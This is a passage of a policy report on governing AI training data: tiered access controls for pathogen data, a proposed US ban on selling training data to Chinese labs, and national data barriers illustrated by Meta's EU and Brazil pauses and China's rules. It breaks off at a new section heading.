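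Some of the proposed safeguards are also not ready. The framework requires confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the people running the machines, for BDL-3. But the paper says hiding data this way throughout a research project may be "very difficult or impossible", and that few academics have the hardware. Identifying users by how they type takes months of observation per person. Decoy records can expose a thief, but they could also end up in an honest researcher's results. A first version would probably have to rely on simpler methods, such as identity checks, logs and human review.

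### Whether dangerous abilities need functional data

BDL-3 and BDL-4 depend on the assumption that a model cannot learn from genomes alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Bloomfield and colleagues find this plausible because those outcomes depend on what happens inside cells and whole organisms, which is too complex and noisy to predict from a genome. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an earlier paper by several members of the same group, said only that models "may struggle" with the most worrying tasks if they have no robust data on pathogens' characteristics.

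The group concedes that the assumption could be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus reproduces, from sequences without functional data. If models can learn enough from large volumes of sequences, the framework would need revision.

The best evidence comes from the filtering experiments with ESM-2, Evo 2 and ESM3, but these concern viral sequences, which belong in BDL-1. Such sequences are the hardest data to control because most existing ones are public and would stay public. The experiments did not measure what a model gains from functional data on viruses, which is the question for BDL-3 and BDL-4.

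Maiwald and colleagues found that laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins partly made up for the missing viral data. This result counts slightly against the assumption, since some functional knowledge evidently carries over from harmless data that the framework would leave open.

Sequences alone can also be enough for a model to design a working virus. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. But these designs started from a small, well-studied virus, and other researchers found that Evo 2's working genomes stay close to known ones. Making a virus that works is also a different task from making one that spreads better among people. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has yet shown a new, AI-designed human pathogen working in the laboratory.

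People with a good laboratory could also make their own functional data by testing a model's suggestions and training it on the results. Researchers have already automated much of this cycle for ordinary proteins. Doing this takes money, equipment and skilled staff, so the framework would probably hinder a small group much more than a government weapons programme.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom helped write the BDL proposal, have started the empirical work needed to confirm that biological data access controls would buy time. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody is doing this work, but it seems broadly right about functional data. A direct test would be to train matching models with and without functional data on a harmless virus, such as one that infects bacteria, and compare their predictions.

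Jassi Pannu, senior author on the Science paper, told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth preventing the worst outcomes even if nobody knows when they might arrive. A government can also open a restricted dataset later, but it cannot recall a public one. This is a good argument for restricting new functional data on the most dangerous viruses. It is much weaker for BDL-1, where a new genome often adds little to the many similar ones already online.

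Data may also be easier to control than biological models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biology tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. By contrast, laboratories in the United States generate most of the data that would fall into the higher levels, according to Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. US rules could therefore cover much of it, at least for now.

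If the controls worked, developers could also release more filtered models openly, because outsiders would lack the data to undo the filter.

### Costs to researchers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already controls access to human genetic data to protect privacy. Scientists apply to committees of agency staff, which can take months to decide. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary or designed to block unpopular lines of research, and say that appeals are difficult or impossible. Because of this experience, they include deadlines and appeals in their own framework. They don't give an average waiting time or estimate what their system would cost, so its likely burden is unclear.

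A recent US policy on dangerous experiments shows how long research can stall while officials set up a review system. In June 2025 the NIH suspended projects that it thought might make pathogens more dangerous. The government published its permanent policy in July 2026 and gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the suspended projects must wait until the guidance and review process are ready. If agencies take the full 120 days, some research will have been stopped for about 17 months. A data rule might cause less disruption than this policy, which restricts experiments, because scientists could keep working while they waited for a classification.

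Many people whose data turns out to be harmless would also have to do the paperwork. The July policy requires institutions to check all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, including projects nobody thinks are risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The BDL framework would require scientists producing pathogen data to classify it before they began. This might take five minutes if the rule is clear, but a vague rule could send routine studies to a committee.

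Poorer institutions would find all this harder because they have fewer administrators to handle agreements and may struggle to pay a facility's usage fees. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes the Science paper as saying that governments should not let biosecurity exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. The proposed remedy is for Congress to fund a shared facility. That could help small American laboratories, but Congress might be less willing to pay for researchers abroad, who could also have more trouble proving their identity to an American agency.

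Results would also be harder to check. Scientists can often download the data behind a virology paper and repeat the analysis, but under the framework they would need approval first. The facility would also keep only the variables needed for a project's stated aims and store summaries instead of raw sequences where possible, so an error in the raw data might go unnoticed. OpenSAFELY's public log reduces this problem because outsiders can see what a researcher ran, even if they cannot run it themselves.

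Universities also reward academics for openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. He doubts that they would give similar credit for a managed-access tool, which also costs money to host for years. He is writing about AI tools, but a scientist who restricts access to a valuable dataset could lose recognition in the same way.

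The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that restricting large amounts of biological data is impractical and more likely to hinder research. This is a serious objection to BDL-1 if the Board defines it broadly. It applies much less to BDL-3 and BDL-4, which should contain far fewer datasets and affect far fewer people. Yassif, who supports managed access, also considers it an open question whether controls need to cover more of biology than human pathogens to be effective.

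A common system might help some researchers. Biological data is already scattered across many databases with different formats and rules. EBRC (2026), a group that promotes engineering biology, wants a single data-use agreement to replace the current mix of agreements. Researchers who now fill in several applications could then fill in one. But this benefit comes from standardising the rules, which governments could do without restricting any new data.

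### The outbreak exemption

Delays would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak".

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies this exemption to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such work to choose their vaccine designs before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to exempt it before anyone knew how serious the disease was, and might not have met by then.

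The essay praises the framework and presents this as an implementation problem. The problem is large because a few weeks' delay to a vaccine could do more harm than years of restrictions would prevent. An automatic trigger would be faster than a panel but could still come late. For example, the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 20 days after the first genome of the virus appeared.

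A better rule might leave data on any newly discovered human disease open unless the Board decides otherwise. The regulator would then have to act quickly, instead of the scientists. The rule would also permanently release detailed data on some dangerous viruses, since nobody can restrict the copies once the outbreak is over. For a virus that is already spreading everywhere, the release is probably worth it, because vaccines and immunity make the virus less useful as a weapon.

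The exemption does not help with detecting outbreaks. The National Academies describe AI systems that continuously monitor genomic data for signs of a new pathogen. These systems need a steady flow of sequences from many sources before anyone has declared an outbreak, and BDL-1's download limits could hinder them. Public-health agencies would need standing permission to collect this data in bulk, or new sequences would have to stay unrestricted.

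### Adoption by late 2026

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the United States had no federal framework for judging the misuse risks of biological training data. Developers therefore decide for themselves what to exclude, and few seem to exclude anything. The report cites a review of about 370 biological models, in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying papers described any safeguard, such as filtering, access controls or safety tests.

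Sherwood-Randall and colleagues support a system much like the BDLs. They want the NIH to extend the graded controls it uses for human genetic data to more of the datasets that developers use to train AI. The NIH could build on its existing practice of keeping its most sensitive genetic data in cloud facilities and limiting downloads. They also propose a standard credential for trusted researchers and faster access for accredited institutions. They worry most that, as things stand, each database will end up with its own levels of control, which could restrict harmless data in one place and leave dangerous data open in another.

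The NIH could act without Congress by attaching conditions to its grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this as a stopgap, but the conditions would not cover companies and privately funded laboratories. They also think the NIH is too close to the scientists it funds to judge them neutrally, so they want a separate board and a law that binds everyone.

The July 2026 US policy on experiments relies less on lists of named pathogens and more on what an experiment could produce, much as the BDLs are based on what a model could learn from a dataset. In August, the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed new safety rules for laboratory work with all biological hazards, with comments due by 19 October. These measures address danger in the laboratory, so a scientist can follow the safety rules and still post the resulting data online.

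Outside government, Yassif points to managed access at CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development and uses AI to speed it up. In Congress, the most relevant bill aims mainly to make data easier to get. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal, introduced in June, for the Department of Energy to build a single entry point to high-quality biological data. The portal would be a convenient place to check identities and enforce levels, and designing those checks before it opens would be much easier than adding them afterwards.

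## Barring the sale of training data to rival states

The biological data controls would apply to any unapproved user, whatever their nationality. Some American politicians and writers want to target one country by barring US companies from selling training data to Chinese AI developers. Dagher (2026) sets out a detailed plan in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, which the legal site Lawfare published in September. He wants to keep the United States ahead of China, so his plan would let American developers go on buying as much data as they liked.

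### What the vendors sell

AI developers now buy much of their post-training data from specialist vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Some of this data is expert demonstrations, such as a doctor's written diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Vendors also sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks where a model practises and a program grades its attempts.

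ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to use and writes a rubric for grading the results, often with help from consultants and designers. Coding environments can take less work to build. Vendors buy companies' old code and the records of bugs their engineers fixed, so a developer can give its model the faulty version and check whether the model finds the fix.

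Good environments are expensive. A realistic copy of a workplace that runs on a messaging service like Slack costs about $300,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Dagher. Mercor had 256 professionals, including former bankers and management consultants, spend five to ten days constructing simulated firms for one test suite. Vendors can sell a finished environment to several developers unless one pays for exclusive use. Dagher says exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five, while ChinaTalk says American labs may pay up to that multiple.

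Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, put each leading lab's spending on such data at roughly $1 billion a year. The vendors have since grown quickly. Mercor's annualised revenue was $500 million in September 2025, according to the magazine feature *Feeding the machine*, and about $2 billion by mid-2026. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, citing fundraising documents obtained by The Information, reports that 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from model developers and that it paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

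Dagher says four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, citing "one industry count" without saying whose. ChinaTalk describes dozens of vendors, with new ones constantly starting up. Both could be right, but the small firms matter for a ban because buyers can go to them if the largest four refuse to sell.

### Reported sales to Chinese labs

Dagher puts the six largest Chinese labs' spending on US data companies at more than $500 million a year. The figure comes from a Forbes report of 5 August 2026, though other accounts of that report give it as roughly $500 million. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the number, based on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that the estimate covers more than training environments, for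 which the reports give no separate figure.

The figures for two individual vendors, Mercor and AfterQuery, add up to less than a fifth of the $500 million. Forbes also reported that Chinese customers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be $40 million a year at its $2 billion annual rate. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) gives at least $50 million a year for AfterQuery, a smaller vendor. Surge is big enough to supply much of the rest, since Reuters put its 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion, but the $500 million total could also be too high.

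The evidence that the trade exists is better than the evidence about its size. ChinaTalk found at least nine US vendors that sell to Chinese labs and saw data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The evidence about Surge is weaker. Dagher quotes SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which believes that Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but he calls this speculation.

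Some of these contracts are for off-the-shelf datasets that a vendor sells to many customers, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of the Forbes investigation. ChinaTalk says Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. Vendors have good reason to sell extra copies quickly, because a dataset loses value as models improve.

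### How the ban would work

The plan has six main steps:

1. The president issues an executive order declaring the supply of AI development services to "countries of concern", including China, a national security emergency.
2. The Justice Department writes a rule listing the services it covers, from expert-written reasoning to training environments.
3. Officials keep a list of Chinese AI developers, and US vendors may not sell to them directly.
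4. Before selling to any other customer, a vendor finds out who really owns it and what the data will be used to train.
5. A vendor that ignores obvious warning signs is liable.
6. Datasets available to the general public and open-source environments remain exempt.

Suppose an unfamiliar company in Singapore orders $5 million worth of coding environments. The vendor would have to look into who owns the company and ask what model it is training. If Tencent owned the company and was on the list, the vendor would have to refuse. If the company seemed to have no engineers and no model, the vendor could be liable for making the sale without asking why the company wanted the data.

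Hausenloy and colleagues proposed similar customer checks for data vendors in general, to prevent misuse. Dagher thinks such checks are practical because data vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, whereas a chatbot company has millions. He also expects help from whistleblowers, who can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in such cases. But a contractor who writes medical questions may not know who will buy them, so useful tips would probably have to come from sales staff and managers.

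Other supporters want narrower restrictions. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, calls for targeted restrictions on proprietary training products but none on public research or open academic datasets. Townhall reports that the group also wants federal contractors on sensitive AI work to disclose any help they give to strategically important Chinese companies.

King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, would make vendors choose between US government contracts and customers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Tencent is on that list but disputes the label. This approach needs less new administrative machinery than a general ban, but it gives the government little leverage over a vendor that earns more from Chinese customers than from the US government. The data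 vendor Surge's known contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small.

### The existing rule on personal data

Dagher would build on the Data Security Program, which the Justice Department brought into force in April 2025 to carry out a 2024 executive order by President Biden. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency.

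The program limits the transfer of Americans' personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. It covers six kinds of data, including health, financial and location records, once a dataset includes more than a set number of people, such as 10,000 for health records or 100 for human genomes. Removing names does not exempt a dataset. US companies may not sell such data to Chinese buyers. If they sell it to other foreign buyers, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries. Violators face fines and, in criminal cases, prison.

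The program does not cover most commercial training data because that data is not about real people. The rule excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even when that data is a trade secret. It would cover the records of 20,000 real patients but not a doctor's worked solutions to 20,000 invented cases, though an AI developer might well find the solutions more useful.

### Free speech and informational materials

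IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict informational materials such as books, films and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The First Amendment may also protect sales of data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

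Dagher's answer is to regulate data as a service that a vendor builds to a customer's specifications, and to leave public datasets alone. The Justice Department already reads the exemption narrowly, as protecting expressive material but not technical or functional data. That reading probably makes it easier to regulate training environments, which are mostly software. Written demonstrations are harder to regulate because a lawyer's analysis of an invented contract dispute looks much like a textbook chapter.

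Dagher's approach fits off-the-shelf datasets badly. The vendor has already finished them, so selling another copy is hardly a custom service, yet these are the datasets that let a Chinese lab buy material American labs have already tested. A vendor might also claim the public exemption by offering a dataset to anyone who pays, so the rule would need to define "available to the general public" as free to download. Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a separate law, though vendors could still challenge that law on free-speech grounds.

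### China's limits on its own data

China has been considering export limits too. *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (Capacity, July 2026), relaying the Financial Times, said that the Commerce Ministry had consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance on limiting transfers of key training data abroad. Dagher cites the consultation as evidence that Beijing also regards training data as strategic.

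On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control list. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls such data "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

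This part of the draft seems meant to keep state secrets from leaking through models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) groups the draft's training-data controls with those meant mainly to protect state security, separate from those that protect companies' inventions. Dagher instead worries about the sale of professional skill that is neither secret nor personal.

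The draft was open for public comment for a month, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately. Like Dagher, the ministry would exempt what is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry says the controls will keep AI "safe and controllable" while encouraging open-source work.

### Ways around a ban

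A ban on vendors' sales would be much easier to enforce than a ban on copying web pages, because investigators could examine contracts and payments. It would work best against custom orders, since a developer that buys environments usually comes back for more with a list of things its model still gets wrong, and a long relationship is hard to hide behind a front company.

A finished dataset is easy to pass on. A foreign company with no visible link to China could buy it legally and send a copy to Beijing, and a ban on resale would help only if someone could detect the breach. Dagher replies that people also smuggle chips, and that this is no reason to start exporting the best ones. He is right that a rule some people evade can still raise costs. But a smuggled dataset, unlike a smuggled chip, can be copied for every lab in China.

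Labs may also be able to buy stolen data. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. If the claims are true, better security at data vendors could matter as much as checks on their customers.

US law would not stop most foreign vendors from taking over the business. Palazzolo reported in The Information that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in data labelling, was increasingly serving Chinese model builders. Washington could ask its allies to adopt the same rule, but Dagher does not discuss this in the article.

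Chinese companies are also building their own supply of training data. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task to show an AI system how they work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for more experts to take part.

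Dagher doubts that China can catch up quickly. He quotes Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Epoch AI's interviews with 18 practitioners partly support Dagher's view, because they suggest that quality control is harder than finding experts. China has plenty of experts, but its vendors would need time to learn how to manage them. A ban would give those vendors both practice and customers, since Chinese labs would have no better supplier.

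### Distillation as a substitute

A Chinese lab can also avoid the vendors by distillation, which means training its model on another model's outputs. For example, it can ask a leading American model for thousands of good presentations and train on those instead of buying a training environment for making slides. The Chinese lab then gets some of the benefit of the experts and practice runs that the American developer has already paid for.

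American companies forbid distilling their models in their terms of service but have trouble preventing it. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) described Chinese developers opening fraudulent accounts and sending huge numbers of questions. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap*, Anthropic has made similar accusations against Z.ai and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, and neither has commented.

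Distillation is much cheaper and takes much less computing power than practice in an environment, but it may not improve a model as much. ChinaTalk argues that purchased environments matter more because practice comes last in training and produces the gains that are hardest to achieve. Its evidence is mixed. Mistral Large 4, a French model, reportedly gained more from practice, while MiMo-V2.6, a Chinese one, gained more from the earlier stage in which distillation takes place.

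A lab can combine the two methods by having a strong model build the environments. ChinaTalk expects this to become a reasonable alternative to buying an older product. Dagher himself cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Chinese labs distil American models because China's data industry is immature. If so, a ban on data sales would push them further towards distillation, and the ban would achieve much less unless American companies also got better at stopping distillation.

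### What a ban would gain and cost

Six labs spending a combined $500 million a year would average about $83 million each, roughly a twelfth of Hovde's $1 billion figure for a leading lab. The comparison understates what the Chinese labs get. If all their purchases were non-exclusive, exclusive rights to the same products might have cost up to $2.5 billion.

Dagher does not estimate how long a ban would delay Chinese companies. Forbes BiH says that purchased datasets let them skip months of development and testing. ChinaTalk adds that the datasets save computing power, citing a study in which practice attempts took up more than 70% of the time in this kind of training. A lab still has to run the attempts in a good environment, though, so buying one saves only the runs it would have wasted on bad ones, not all of that time.

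A ban would probably set Chinese labs back by some months at first, mainly in office work and other specialised tasks. The delay would shrink as the labs found other suppliers and as models became better at making training data. A few months could still matter to someone who cares mostly about relative position, because industry leaders in both countries describe China's best model as only months behind.

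The American data industry as a whole could afford to lose these sales. Mercor's annual revenue rate of $2 billion is four times the reported total for sales to China. AfterQuery would suffer badly, because half of its $100 million in annual revenue reportedly comes from China. In December, after the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI attacked Mercor for selling to China, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive put the Chinese share of its revenue at under 1%. Both founders have built competing businesses, so they have an interest in criticizing Mercor.

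Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers. The company seems to expect its Chinese business to grow, so current sales may understate both what a ban would cost American vendors and what it would deny Chinese labs.

Retaliation could cost the United States more than the lost sales. In June 2026, The Jerusalem Post described Chinese regulations that let Beijing ban foreign entities from trading with China if their home countries restrict Chinese investment. A ban on data sales would not by itself trigger that power, but the power is an example of the kind of response Beijing has prepared. China's export-control list also covers the processing of rare earths and battery materials, on which other countries depend heavily.

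Chinese commentators already see data as the next area of conflict after chips. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), accuses American politicians of using national security as a pretext and of refusing to tolerate even a vendor that gets 2% of its revenue from China.

A ban limited to data for hacking and dangerous biology would affect fewer sales and have a clearer safety purpose. ChinaTalk warns that coding environments can make a model better at attacking computer systems, and that biology environments might help with weapons. Tencent was looking to buy cybersecurity data at a conference in Seoul, according to Roko's Basilisk. Even this ban may come late for hacking, since Z.ai claimed in August that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. It would also be hard to define, because the same exercises teach a model to find security flaws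 whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

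## Dividing data along national borders

A ban on selling training data to China would restrict trade in one kind of product with one country. Many governments already restrict far more of the data that crosses their borders, from bank records to foreign news sites. They imposed these restrictions for reasons other than governing AI, but the results give some idea of what would happen if governments divided the world's training data by country.

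### Four kinds of division

The most familiar way to divide data along national borders is blocking, in which a government orders network operators to stop residents from reaching certain foreign sites, as China does. A crawler inside the country can't reach those sites either, but its operator can run it from a server abroad or download an archive such as Common Crawl. Blocking may therefore do little to restrict a developer's training data, even if it greatly limits what ordinary people read.

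Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) shows that these laws vary widely. Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years but lets them send copies abroad, so the law would not stop a foreign developer from training on them. Indonesia's much stricter rule keeps data in the country unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there, so a foreign developer would have to train inside Indonesia or do without the data. The developer might still be able to take the finished model home, unless the law treated the model's parameters as local data.

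Other laws let data leave only with approval. The EU approves some transfers of personal data in advance, either by deciding that the receiving country protects the data well enough or by approving contract terms that companies can use. For developers, this mostly means paperwork. China reviews some exports case by case, which lets officials delay a dataset for months or refuse it outright.

Incompatible technical standards divide data without forbidding anything. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, recalls that computers from different makers in the 1980s often couldn't work together because their designs differed so much. A country could run its own system of web addresses, so that the same address led to different sites in different places. A crawler built for one system would miss pages on the other. But a developer needs only one machine that can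 use both, so incompatible standards are probably the weakest barrier to training. Alternative address systems have also attracted very few users so far.

Hosting a model locally differs from all of these because it controls where new data goes when people use the model and has no effect on what the model has already learned. A German bank might run an American model in Frankfurt so that its customers' questions never leave the country. This could satisfy a localisation law or avoid the need for approval to send the questions abroad. But the developer may have trained the model in Texas on web pages from around the world, including sites that a German user could not open.

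How much a division hurts a developer depends mainly on how much data is on its side of the border. Suppose a country holding a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus closes its data to foreigners. Under the re-estimated scaling formula, a foreign developer's loss rises by only about 0.001. A developer limited to that country's data faces the 90% cut from the earlier example, and its loss rises by 0.048 if it doesn't repeat any text. Closing the border completely in both directions would therefore mostly harm the country's own laboratories.

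### No worked-out plan to govern AI this way

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan to govern advanced AI by dividing data between countries. The closest is Dagher's proposed ban on sales to China, which covers a few commercial products but not the open web. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend customer checks and secure storage, but none of their five measures divides data by nationality.

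Existing barriers serve purposes other than governing advanced AI. The OECD/WTO study lists privacy, access for regulators, national security, protection from hackers, and the wish to help domestic companies. The US Data Security Program, for example, limits sales of Americans' personal data on national security grounds. *Internet Fragmentation*, a guide from the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, describes dozens of other policies that could divide the network, none of them an attempt to control advanced AI. They include Russia's national address system and the gateways that Cambodia and Nepal planned for all their international traffic.

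A plan to divide data along national borders would have to explain how this makes AI safer, which seems hard. A government that keeps data within its borders still leaves it available to its own developers, so each group of countries could still train a dangerous model on its own supply. Even if the world's text were divided into ten equal parts, each part would, by Caputo's figures, contain more than leading models used in early 2025. In practice, the parts would be very unequal, so some countries would fall behind while the leaders carried on. Every group would also still have old copies of the web.

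### Europe's pause on training with users' posts

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people in Europe wherever a company processes their data. It does not require Meta to keep Europeans' posts in Europe. But when a regulator objects to Meta training on those posts, the objection divides the training data much as a border would, because Meta can still use posts from other countries.

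In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Users would have had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The DPC objected, with support from Hamburg's regulator, and by 14 June Meta had agreed to pause. Law360's *Meta delays EU AI launch after Irish DPC intervenes* (2024) reports that the company said it was disappointed and remained confident that its approach was legal.

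The pause lasted just over 11 months. During that time, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the Irish regulator asked its European counterparts for a common opinion on how privacy law applies to AI models, and they issued one in December 2024. Meta then revised its plans and set 27 May 2025 as the date to begin training.

By that time Meta had made several concessions. It had notified users in both 2024 and 2025, simplified the opt-out form, and given users more time to make old posts private. It had also added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The plan had never included private posts. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

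The pause did not stop Meta from building new models, which it trained without the disputed posts. It released Llama 3.1, which included its largest open-weight model up to then, in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. No public comparison seems to show how much better these models would have been with the posts, but captions and comments probably wouldn't have added much general ability.

Meta launched its chatbot, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023 (Kroet, 2025) but not in Europe until March 2025. In June 2024, Meta had argued that without Europeans' posts it could offer them only a second-rate service. But it launched the chatbot in Europe two months before it began training on those posts, so the missing data was evidently not the only cause of the delay.

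### Brazil's order to Meta

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted faster than the Irish regulator and lifted its restriction sooner. Meta's new privacy policy, which allowed training on public posts, took effect on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the ANPD ordered the company to stop training on Brazilians' personal data.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Meta claimed a "legitimate interest" in the data, a legal ground that can allow a company to use personal data without consent. The ANPD replied that posts can reveal a person's political, religious or sexual preferences, and that Brazilian law does not allow companies to use such sensitive data on this ground. It also said that people who had shared photos with friends years earlier could not have expected Meta to train AI on those photos. It was especially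 concerned about children, since Meta had not explained how the training would serve their interests.

The ANPD also objected that Meta had treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. European users had received emails and notifications in the app, while Brazilians had to find the change on Meta's privacy page. They then had to go through eight steps to reach the form for refusing.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld the order because the company had promised improvements without giving a date. It lifted the order on 30 August, after 59 days, once Meta had submitted a detailed plan. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training started and to let people refuse in fewer clicks, even if they had no account. The ban on using data from anyone under 18 remained.

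During the suspension, Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, according to NDTV. Brazilian users temporarily lost products that did not need new training data to keep working. When Reuters asked a few days after the order ended whether the tools would return, Meta did not answer directly.

There is no sign that the suspension harmed Meta's models outside Brazil, and the company released Llama 3.1 three weeks into it. It is unclear whether Meta had trained on some Brazilian posts before the order. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ANPD did not specify in its decisions what would happen to any such data, although a model may keep what it has learned from posts even after the company deletes them. The ANPD lifted the suspension before finishing its main inspection, so it had not yet ruled on whether the training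 was legal.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* puts the threatened fine at 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, so ignoring the order for the full 59 days would have cost Meta only around half a million dollars. The company probably complied because it wanted to keep doing business in a country with 102 million active Facebook users. That pressure would not work on a developer with no customers or staff in Brazil.

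### China's filtered internet

China has the most extensive barriers of the three and has kept them much longer. Its firewall has blocked foreign sites for more than two decades, and newer rules govern what developers may include in training data.

A Chinese standards committee issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* in 2024. Under it, developers must assess each source before collecting from it and check the material again afterwards. They may not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy information". A draft had already barred information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires networks to block. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes the final version as stricter.

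Taken literally, these rules could keep a lot of foreign writing out of Chinese models, but the committee expects developers to use foreign text. The 2024 document tells them to match it with domestic sources, and TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) required them to include more foreign-language content. Translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, say in a note to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the later national standard, since its AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

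Other laws restrict the export of data. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep "important data" in China. Companies generally need a government security assessment before they export such data, or personal data on more than a million people. These rules do little to limit a Chinese laboratory that trains its models in China. They could deprive foreign laboratories of Chinese hospital or factory records, but those laboratories would have had trouble getting private records anyway.

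The firewall has not kept Chinese laboratories from using the foreign web. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American laboratories largely pretrain on the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so a barrier that confined developers to Chinese text would severely cut their supply. Laboratories rarely publish full lists of their sources, so Qian's claim is hard to check, but DeepSeek provided some direct evidence in 2024 when it reported taking 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from Common Crawl.

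Chinese developers may have more trouble getting Chinese text. Qian notes that the social platforms WeChat and Rednote block outside crawlers and that Chinese companies have little reason to exchange data. A rival laboratory in Beijing may therefore be unable to use some of the richest sources in its own country because the companies that hold them want to keep an advantage, not because of the firewall.

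### Whether the barriers held China's laboratories back

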